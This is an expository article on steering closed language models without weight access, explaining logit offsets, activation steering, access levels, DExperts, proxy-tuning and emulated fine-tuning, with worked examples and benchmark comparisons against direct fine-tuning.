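# Steering Closed Language Models Without Weight Access: Proxy-Tuning and Logit Arithmetic

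## What does it mean to steer a model without opening it?

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Many steering methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine everything the model computes. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run, from closed-weight or proprietary models, which outsiders can reach only through an app or an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). An outsider sends a closed model text and gets text back, sometimes with a few numbers attached. Because of how a model produces text, the numbers returned with it are enough to change the model's behaviour considerably.

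### From scores to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens match whole words. In other languages they tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, called the context, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

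pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the context "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. A program then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the context and runs the network again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 77 percent. The program repeats this process for every token, so a change to the scores at one step also changes the context for every later step.

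One common setting, the temperature, divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44 to 59 percent. Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter but never changes the order of the tokens. A logit offset can change the order. It is a vector with one number per token, which a program adds to the logits before the softmax. If the offset is 1 for "your" and 0 for the other three words, "your" rises from 15 to 32 percent and overtakes "the", which drops to 26. In general, adding d to one token's logit multiplies its odds against each unchanged token by exp(d), so an offset of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

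Adding the same number to every logit, however, doesn't change the probabilities. If every logit rises by c, every exponential is multiplied by exp(c), and that factor cancels in the division. If all four logits in the example rise by 2, the probabilities are still 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves this and also the converse, that two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit. The converse holds because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities determines the difference between their logits.

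This matters for outsiders because an interface may report log-probabilities (logprobs for short) instead of logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the subtracted term is the same for every token at that step. In the example it is 2.01, so the log-probabilities are −0.81, −1.11, −1.91 and −2.51. Add 1 to the log-probability of "your", apply the softmax, and the result is again 32 percent. The substitution still works when a correction adds and subtracts the logits of several models, since each model contributes only its own constant to the total. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a few lines of code that recover usable logits in this way, by taking logarithms and adding a constant that the user may choose. The code first adds a billionth to each probability, because a probability rounded to zero has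 no logarithm.

A complete set of log-probabilities therefore works as well as the logits. But if an interface returns scores for only the five most likely tokens, the user has no scores to offset for the other tokens.

### Changing a model from inside

A standard way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages that follow: training on instructions and good responses, training on people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. Fine-tuning means any training that starts from an already pretrained model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes it as replacing the weights W with W + δW, where δW is a constant learned in training. The large model that somebody wants to steer is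 called the target model, and fine-tuning its own weights is called direct tuning.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. A network consists of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers for every token position, the activations, usually written h. During a run, the person steering adds a fixed direction to them at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v is the steering vector, and the number α is the steering strength. To compute v, researchers run the model on prompts that show a behaviour and on prompts that show its opposite, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs to reduce noise. The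 two prompts in each of these pairs contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so whatever they share cancels out. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns, however, that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the vector may then encode those differences instead of the intended concept.

Activation steering is similar to fine-tuning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector at a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, a constant that is one of the model's trained parameters. Activation steering could therefore be called a very small fine-tune that lasts as long as the run. A logit offset is also an addition, but to the logits z at the end of the network instead of the activations h inside it. After an intervention in the middle, the remaining layers compute with the altered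 activations, whereas only the softmax comes after a logit offset. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that adding the vector to the last set of activations reliably broke the syntax of the output, perhaps because the attention layers, which combine information across the text, could no longer integrate the change. This is some reason to expect little from a fixed addition at the output, and more from an offset that a program recomputes for each new context.

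One reason to steer a model at run time, even when fine-tuning works, is to avoid the training. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to compute a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors. The saving in time is modest, but the saving in memory probably matters more with larger models, because computing a vector does not require the backward pass, the step in training that calculates how to adjust each weight.

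Another advantage is that the strength of steering can be adjusted. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter version for corrigibility, which means accepting correction and change by the model's operators. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45 at a strength of −1, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 at +1. The useful range is limited because larger multipliers made the text worse.

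Steering is also easy to undo. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) include reversibility among their criteria for comparing ways of adapting a model, and describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse. An owner who has kept the old weights can go back to them, but this requires storing and loading a second copy. With steering, the same copy can serve one request with full-strength steering and the next with none. These advantages also apply to a logit offset, except that any other models used to compute it have to run alongside the target.

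### What an outsider can reach

The usual names for levels of access to a model come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is unrestricted, and includes reading the weights, fine-tuning the model and computing gradients, which measure how each weight affects the output.

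Other papers define the access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. *BBox-Adapter* (2024) reserves "black-box" for models that return no probabilities. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which steers a large model with the difference that tuning makes to a small one. It calls its target models black-box but assumes access to the logits of the entire vocabulary. So a method said to "work on black-box models" may need only text, or it may need a hundred thousand logits per token.

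The clearest way to classify cases of steering is by what the user can access: text alone (black-box), text with token probabilities (grey-box), and activations or weights (white-box).

| Within reach | Label | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Black-box | Rewrite the prompt; collect several answers and choose one; edit the answer with another model |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Grey-box | Reweight the listed tokens at each step; tokens off the list have no known score |
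| Full logits, or all log-probabilities | Grey-box | Add any offset to the whole vocabulary and choose the next token from the result |
| Activations, to read and change | White-box | Compute a steering vector and add it at a chosen layer |
| Weights | White-box | Fine-tune the model, and do everything above |

A user who can read a model's output scores can steer it from their own program, which adds an offset to the scores, chooses the token and sends the lengthened text back for the next step. The interface must let the model continue an answer that the user has begun, a feature called prefill. Steering activations requires the ability to change them, because someone who can only observe them can compute v but can't add it. Charnock and colleagues therefore class observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. Users can change activations without having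 a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which users run arbitrary processes on a system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. A company could let customers steer activations on those terms while keeping its weights private.

Seeing only the top few logits instead of all of them is a bigger limitation than the table suggests. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's token scores before and after fine-tuning to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, notes that providers cut their lists at different ranks. The method works less well when an interface returns only about five tokens per step and the two models' lists barely overlap. Steering has a similar weakness, because the untuned model may rank the token that a correction would raise the most too low for the interface to return it. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can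 help outsiders reverse-engineer a model's size and architecture, which gives companies a reason to keep the lists short.

### Two standards of comparison

With access to a model's full logits, it is possible in principle to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning or activation steering on its output probabilities without changing its weights or activations. Suppose a fine-tuned or activation-steered copy of the target model existed, with the same vocabulary. At each step, the offset for each token would be the copy's log-probability minus the target's. Adding these offsets to the target's logits would reproduce the copy's probabilities exactly. A perfect set of offsets therefore exists for every context, but someone without the copy has to find or approximate it another way. Methods that work on the logits are, in effect, different ways of estimating these offsets.

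Whether a guess is good enough depends on what "from inside" means, and the literature often conflates two meanings. Liu and colleagues aim to match direct tuning. They measure the gap closed, which is the steered model's improvement over the untuned target divided by the improvement from direct tuning. If the untuned model scores 20 on a test, the directly tuned one 70 and the steered one 60, the method has closed 80 percent of the gap. This measure suits skills that a test can score, such as arithmetic or following instructions. It is less informative when the directly tuned model is poor, because a poor fine-tune is easy to match, and a method that beats it scores above 100 percent.

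To match activation steering, a method must move a trait, such as flattery or refusal, as far in either direction as activation steering can before the text deteriorates. There is no tuned model to define a 100 percent score for this. A method might close most of the gap to a tuned model on an arithmetic test and still give poor control over how readily a model refuses requests.

Neither standard is always harder to meet. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to make their steering vectors. The fine-tuned model reached high accuracy on held-out questions of the same type, but for three of the seven behaviours, adding the steering vector pushed it further in both directions than fine-tuning alone had. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the steering vector's effect carried over to open-ended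 questions but fine-tuning's did not. An output-level method that equalled direct tuning in that case would still have fallen short of activation steering.

Published comparisons seldom measure a steering method against both prompting and fine-tuning. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats training, activation edits and changes to the logits as three families of steering, and reports that its own logit-level method outperforms prompting and earlier logit-level methods. That result doesn't show how close the method comes to fine-tuning or activation editing. Ostermann and colleagues find a similar gap in research on activation steering, where most papers compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and few compare them with fine-tuning.

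## How does proxy-tuning work, and why should it?

Proxy-tuning computes its logit offsets by subtracting one small model's logits from another's. The formula comes from earlier work on toxic text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) trained an expert model on text with a desired quality and an anti-expert on text with the opposite quality. As a third model generated text, *DExperts* added the expert's logits to that model's and subtracted the anti-expert's. For example, an anti-expert trained on toxic comments scores "her" higher than "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", so subtracting its logits lowers the score of "her" relative to "his".

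The main experiment steered GPT-2 Large, an open-weight model with 774 million parameters. The researchers made the anti-expert by tuning a copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert by tuning another copy on about 1.4 million that none had marked. The steered and unsteered models continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity. Unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 percent of the prompts. Steering at a strength of α = 2 cut this to 12.8 percent. It also made the text somewhat less natural, raising its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a larger model, from 25.5 to 32.4.

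The contrast between the two models mattered more than the harmless training data. The expert alone still produced toxic text for 46 percent of prompts. When the researchers kept the anti-expert but used unmodified GPT-2 as the expert, the figure was 19 percent, though perplexity doubled to 52. Human raters saw a smaller effect than the classifier measured. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percent more often than they judged it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. Part of this difference arises because the classifier's figure counts the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters compared random ones.

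The expert and anti-expert also worked when they were small or trained on little data. A pair built on the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair did, to 11.8 percent, at a perplexity of 38. Another pair, trained on only about 650 toxic comments in three minutes on one graphics processor, did about as well as the best earlier method. Liu, Sap and colleagues also steered a closed model, GPT-3 Ada, through an API that returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

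### The procedure, one token at a time

In 2024 Liu and colleagues kept the formula and changed where the two models come from. In proxy-tuning, the anti-expert is an ordinary small pretrained model, and the expert is the same model after tuning. The difference between their logits is then a record of what tuning changed, and it can cover anything that tuning can teach, such as following instructions or writing code. To produce each token, a program takes these steps:

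1. The target, the expert and the anti-expert all read the same prefix, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each computes its logits.
2. The program combines the three sets of logits: z = z_target + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert).
3. The program applies the softmax to z, picks a token, appends it to the prefix and starts again.

The small models only score continuations of the text that the combined system is writing, and the offset changes with every prefix. The main experiments used α = 1. The three models must share a vocabulary so that their scores for each token can be added together, but the small pair may come from a different family than the target. Liu and colleagues note that matching the vocabulary is feasible even for some closed models, because OpenAI has published the code that splits text into tokens for GPT-4.

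A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that the models produce the following logits.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-expert | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset (expert minus anti-expert) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steered logits at α = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
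| Probability after steering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Tuning made the small model favour B over A, and adding the offset shifts the target in the same direction. At α = 0.5 the steered logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so A and B tie at 0.45 each. At α = 2 they are 0, 3 and 0, and B reaches 0.91. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from real models, using a question about who caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. The untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave probability to both the true answer and a conspiracy theory. The small untuned model favoured the conspiracy theory and the small chat model favoured the truth, so adding their difference made the true answer more likely.

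At α = 1, the same sum can also be grouped another way:

z = z_expert + (z_target − z_anti-expert)

In this reading, the small tuned model generates the text, and the difference between the large and small pretrained models corrects it. In the example, this correction is (0.5, 0, 0). The large model gives A a logit 0.5 higher than the small one does, which reduces B's probability from 0.74 under the tuned model alone to 0.67. Contrastive decoding uses the same difference without a tuned model. Both groupings produce identical text, but they draw attention to different risks. The first suggests that a small model might shift the large model's predictions in the wrong direction, while the second suggests that the ratio between the two pretrained models' probabilities might become enormous for a token that is very unlikely under both.

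Liu, Sap and colleagues removed unlikely tokens before adding the offset, keeping only the target's most likely tokens, which together made up 90 percent of its probability. This protects fluency, but it also prevents the expert from introducing any token that was removed. Liu and colleagues found cases where that would matter. In one, they tuned the small expert on arithmetic problems whose solutions mark the final answer with four hash signs. Over 99.7 percent of the steered answers followed this format, although the target had never been tuned on it.

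Users can adjust the strength α, as in activation steering. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose steadily with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because more strongly steered models declined to answer more often.

### A tuned model as a reward

So far nothing explains why a change that suits a small model should also suit a large one. The usual justification comes from reinforcement learning, in which training raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. When the model being trained is a language model, researchers normally add a penalty for moving away from the original. Fix a prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the untuned model gives to a complete answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The aim is to find the distribution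 p that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p₀, which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

*EXACT* (2026) gives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation includes a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

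r(y) − β(log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Only the reward and the log ratio differ from one answer to another. Solving for p(y) and collecting the rest into a constant C gives

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The formula has the same form as a logit offset but applies to whole answers instead of tokens.

The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

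r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log C

and the last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. Apart from that constant, then, the log ratio between a tuned model and its untuned version is the reward that the tuning optimised. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it the implicit reward. They point out that every tuned model has one, whatever the method of training, because each tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward that its own log ratio defines. This is true by construction, so it would hold equally for a model tuned on nonsense. It turns any pair of models into a reward, but whether that reward is a good one for a different model is a further question.

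The method that follows, emulated fine-tuning, keeps the small pair's reward and replaces the small untuned model with the large one:

p(y) ∝ p_target(y) × p_expert(y) / p_anti-expert(y)

Taking logarithms and applying this to one token at a time gives the proxy-tuning formula at α = 1. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the two methods as almost the same. Other values of α correspond to different penalties for diverging from the target. If the reward is the plain log ratio and the penalty is β, the optimum raises the ratio to the power 1/β, so the steering strength α equals 1/β.

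Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update. The untuned model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, emulated fine-tuning uses a small model to collect evidence about good answers, then uses that evidence to update the better-informed prior of a larger model. The transfer is then plausible if the evidence concerns the answers themselves, and less plausible if it reflects the small model's particular strengths.

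### Pretraining at one size and tuning at another

Mitchell and colleagues developed the method mainly to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from tuning. An ordinary chat model goes through both at the same size, but in their formula the first factor can come from a pretrained model of size N and the ratio from a pair of size M. Proxy-tuning is the case where N is larger than M, which they call up-scaling. They also tried down-scaling, which applies a large pair's correction to a small pretrained model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who has the large tuned model can run it directly, but it lets an experimenter vary one size while holding the other fixed.

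One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model correctly gives high probability only to places, but it favours the wrong city. The small untuned model spreads its probability over places and the year of birth, so the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's favours places over years. The large untuned model gives probability to the right city but also to the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the right city the most probable answer.

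The experiments used models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 256 prompts from each of two datasets, one of everyday requests and the other of questions about subjects such as science and history. GPT-4 judged the answers. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 percent and the large tuned model 100 percent, up-scaling scored nearly 70 percent for factual accuracy and less for helpfulness. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than accuracy. The 70 percent is not comparable to the gap closed, which is measured from the untuned target instead of the small tuned model. The fact-checking was also imperfect. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on only 61 percent of answers, although GPT-4 was right in 77 percent of the 30 disagreements that the researchers examined.

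The result partly supports proxy-tuning, because a large pretrained model seems to keep its knowledge when a small model's correction is added. But helpfulness improved when the pair was larger, which would not have happened if small and large pairs learned the same reward from tuning. The large models had probably learned something in tuning that the small ones had not, and proxy-tuning with a small pair cannot supply it, however the correction is applied.

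Since offsets are rewards on a logarithmic scale, several can be added together. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed their offsets in varying proportions. The trade-off between the two qualities changed smoothly with the proportions, and applying the mixtures to a 70-billion-parameter target model improved both, all without further training.

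At most tokens, the small tuned model's probabilities were almost the same as those of the combined system, but at a few they were very different. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was at the calorie count itself. Because the two usually agree, the small tuned model can save time by drafting several tokens, which the other two models then check in a single pass. With drafts of eight tokens, this sped up generation on the science and history questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output.

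### Where the approximation enters

The emulated fine-tuning formula applies to complete answers, and nobody can list them all to compute the constant that makes their probabilities add up to one. Mitchell and colleagues normalise at each token instead, and acknowledge that this is an approximation. Seeing what it leaves out requires the exact offset for a single token.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive it from the formula for p*. Take a prefix and a candidate for the next token, v. Let V(v) be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways in which the untuned model might finish the answer after v. This average is the soft value of v. Adding up p* over all those endings gives

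p*(v | prefix) ∝ p₀(v | prefix) × V(v)

The ideal offset for each token is therefore log V(v), the log of the expected exponentiated reward over continuations. Cohen and colleagues prove that applying these offsets at every step samples exactly from p*. Generating one token at a time introduces no error as long as each offset accounts for what may come later. The average must be of the exponentiated reward, which gives extra weight to the best continuations. *Q♯* (2025) warns that guiding a model with the plain expected reward can both earn less reward and move the model further from its starting point.

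Estimating V directly would require generating many continuations for every candidate token, but comparing a tuned model with an untuned one makes this unnecessary. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sum of the log ratios between the two models along a partial answer equals the log of the average exponentiated reward over the untuned model's continuations, where the reward is the pair's own implicit reward. The log ratio at a single token is therefore the change in log soft value from adding that token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows a related result for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model's logits already act as estimates of long-run value. Yuan and colleagues used the running totals to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics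 problems, and beat a method that estimates values by generating continuations, with less than a thirty-eighth of its training data. This is good evidence that the totals are informative, though choosing among finished solutions is easier than steering each token.

The small pair therefore supplies soft values for the continuations that the small untuned model would write, which differ from those the large target model would write. Suppose that exp(r/β) is 5 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and that a model can start either by working through a problem or by guessing. The small model often makes mistakes in long calculations, so it is right 10 percent of the time when it works through the problem and 30 percent when it guesses. Its soft values are 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for working and 2.2 for guessing. The large model is right 80 percent of the time when it works and 40 percent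 when it guesses, so its soft values are 4.2 and 2.6. If the large model is initially equally likely to choose either start, the ideal offset raises its probability of working through the problem to 62 percent, while the small pair's offset lowers it to 39 percent.

In this example, the final score is affected less than the first token. If the small model's tuning is perfect, the pair still multiplies the odds of the right answer by 5 at the end, and the share of right answers rises from 60 percent to 84 percent, compared with 88 percent at the optimum. A real small pair would often fail to favour the right answer at the end, and the bad start would then lower the score more.

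Using the small model's continuations and normalising token by token are the same error. Suppose a program could sample whole answers in proportion to p_target × p_expert / p_anti-expert. If the small model's tuning was perfect, the ratio p_expert / p_anti-expert would equal exp(r/β) up to a constant, and the result would be the target's true optimum. Normalising at each token leaves out a factor V_target(v) / V_small(v) for each candidate, which measures how much better the target's prospects are than the small model's after that token. In the example, the factor is 3 for working through the problem and about 1.2 for guessing. If the target is the small model itself, the factor is always 1 and proxy-tuning at α = 1 reproduces the expert. The error also vanishes if the factor is the same for every candidate token, because the softmax ignores a constant. Proxy-tuning should therefore work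 well where a larger model has a similar advantage whichever token comes next, and badly where the larger model could succeed with an approach that the small model can't carry out.

A strength other than α = 1 introduces an error even between models of the same size. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for temperature, which applies the same arithmetic to a single model. Raising each token's probability to a power and normalising at every step differs from raising the probability of whole sequences to that power, because the normalising constants depend on the prefix. Suppose a first token A has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, while B has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. Squaring the probabilities token by token lowers A to 31 percent. Squaring them for whole sequences raises A to 82 percent, because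 B's probability is split among ten continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the whole-sequence version as favouring tokens with few but likely futures. The same argument applies to an offset multiplied by α, so increasing the steering strength moves the result away from both the target and the optimum for that strength.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how large the effect of normalising by token can be. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token favoured bland endings such as "a great guy", because each word is fairly likely after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of complete endings favoured "Carl Sagan". Over 200 endings, the whole-string scores had a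 correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities for a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, indistinguishable from zero. This was a toy experiment with an old model, and it multiplied two prompts instead of applying a tuned pair's ratio, so the size of the effect may not carry over to proxy-tuning. Chan and colleagues propose using sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps many partial texts at once, weights them to make up for the missing factors, and periodically copies the promising ones and drops the rest. It approaches the whole-string distribution as the number of texts grows, but the model has to generate all of them.

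For much of what a model learns from tuning, the omitted factor may matter little. Liu and colleagues looked at which tokens proxy-tuning affected most when it turned a pretrained model into a chat model. In arithmetic solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, which sets out what to calculate, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct. In answers to misleading questions, the largest increases were for tokens in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Such wording and tone probably help a small and a large model to a similar degree. The omitted factor may matter more on the left side of equations, because the two models' chances of success with a given method can differ.

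In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and compared two ways of using it to guide larger models. One applies logit offsets at each token. The other samples several short stretches of text from the large model and keeps those with the highest log ratio between the tuned and untuned GPT-2. Logit offsets did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, using the best of five strengths (α = 4). The search over stretches of text did much better at summarising Reddit posts, even though the researchers had chosen the best strength for the offsets and had barely adjusted their own method. They hypothesise that changing the tone of a review mostly takes swaps of single words, such as "love" for "hate", while a good summary depends on choices that span many tokens.

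## How much of real fine-tuning does proxy-tuning recover?

The first broad test of proxy-tuning used Llama 2, which Meta had released in several sizes, each as a pretrained model and as a chat model. Liu and colleagues steered the pretrained models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (13B and 70B), using the 7B chat model as the expert and the 7B pretrained model as the anti-expert. Meta's 13B and 70B chat models served as the directly tuned comparison. On average, proxy-tuning closed 91 percent of the gap between the pretrained and chat models at 13B and 88 percent at 70B. These averages combine five scores with very different results.

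### Chat tuning, task by task

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and a model's score is how often GPT-4 prefers its answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GSM is a set of arithmetic word problems. Each ToxiGen prompt lists hateful statements about a group of people, and the score is the share of continuations that a classifier rates as toxic. TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions, has a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. In the open-ended version, an answer counts only if it is both truthful and informative. None of the prompts included worked examples.

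| Test (percent) | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed at 70B | Gap closed at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 | 95 |
| GSM | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 | 77 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 | 105 |

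At 70B, proxy-tuning recovered nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen, but only about half of it in arithmetic. The 121 percent recovery on open-ended TruthfulQA partly offsets that shortfall in the average. With each task capped at 100 percent, the average at 70B would be about 83 percent.

That 121 percent is partly due to a weak comparison, since the directly tuned 70B model scored lower on this test than the 7B chat model. The steered 70B model was truthful in 92.3 percent of its answers, against 85.8 percent for the directly tuned one, and about equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge and that steering preserves it. But the steered model scored nine points lower on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The chat expert also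 received a system message with instructions to be honest and not share false information, while the untuned target and anti-expert did not. Some of the offset on TruthfulQA therefore reflects the message instead of the tuning.

Informativeness peaks at α = 0.4, but using α = 1 reduced it little on these questions. Steering the untuned 13B model at α = 1 raised the share of informative answers from 90.7 to 91.4 percent and the share of truthful answers from 56.9 to 90.5 percent.

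A bigger problem with the average is that the small expert does well on its own. By the same formula, replacing the untuned 70B model with the 7B chat model would close 76 percent of the gap on average, so most of the measured benefit is available without running the large model. On the stricter scale of Mitchell and colleagues, which starts from the small tuned model, proxy-tuning at 70B closes 70 percent of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31 percent on GSM and 27 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

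### Code and single tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a small model could transfer a specialty to a larger one. For programming, the expert was the 7B Python version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. In CodexEval, the model must write a Python function that fits a description, and DS-1000 contains programming problems from Stack Overflow. The scores measure the probability that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. For single tasks, the researchers tuned Llama 2 themselves, on either 88,000 questions from TriviaQA or 7,500 GSM problems.

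| Test (percent) | 7B expert alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed at 70B | Gap closed at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32 | 71 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28 | 54 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98 | 84 |
| GSM | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76 | 84 |

The code results are the weakest. Proxy-tuning closed less than a third of the gap at 70B, and the 7B expert alone beat the steered model in three of the four comparisons (both at 13B and one of the two at 70B). Proxy-tuning in effect adds the difference between the large and small pretrained models to the expert. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference is of little use once the expert has specialised, because it reflects only general pretraining. Direct tuning raised the 70B model to 89.2 on CodexEval, far above both the expert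 and the untuned target, and steering with the small pair could not produce that improvement.

The results look much better for single-task tuning, and on TriviaQA the steered 70B model almost matched the directly tuned one. But the test requires an exact match with an accepted answer, so a correct answer phrased differently gets no credit, and part of what the expert learned was how to phrase answers.

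### What the untuned model could already do

An untuned model's score depends heavily on how the question is asked. Asked how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, the untuned 13B model answered "$16" and stopped. The steered model worked out how many eggs she had left, multiplied by the price and correctly answered $18. The untuned model may have been able to do this arithmetic too, but nothing in the prompt made it write out the steps.

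Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that the untuned 70B model scored 56.8 percent on GSM when the prompt contained eight worked examples. Liu and colleagues left out such examples because the chat models had trouble following their format, and the untuned model scored 9.6. With the examples, it did better than the directly tuned chat model (51.8) and slightly better than the model steered by the GSM expert (53.9). The two teams may have scored answers differently, so a three-point difference means little. But the examples alone seem to have improved the model's arithmetic about as much as proxy-tuning did. If the baseline is 56.8 instead of 9.6, proxy-tuning closed none of the gap to direct tuning on GSM, which reached 67.9.

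The same is probably true of the trivia questions. *Llama 2* reports a score of 82.4 percent for the untuned 70B model on a different subset of TriviaQA, without examples, while Liu and colleagues measured 45.2 percent. The subsets are too different for a direct comparison, but the model could evidently answer many more questions than the lower score indicates.

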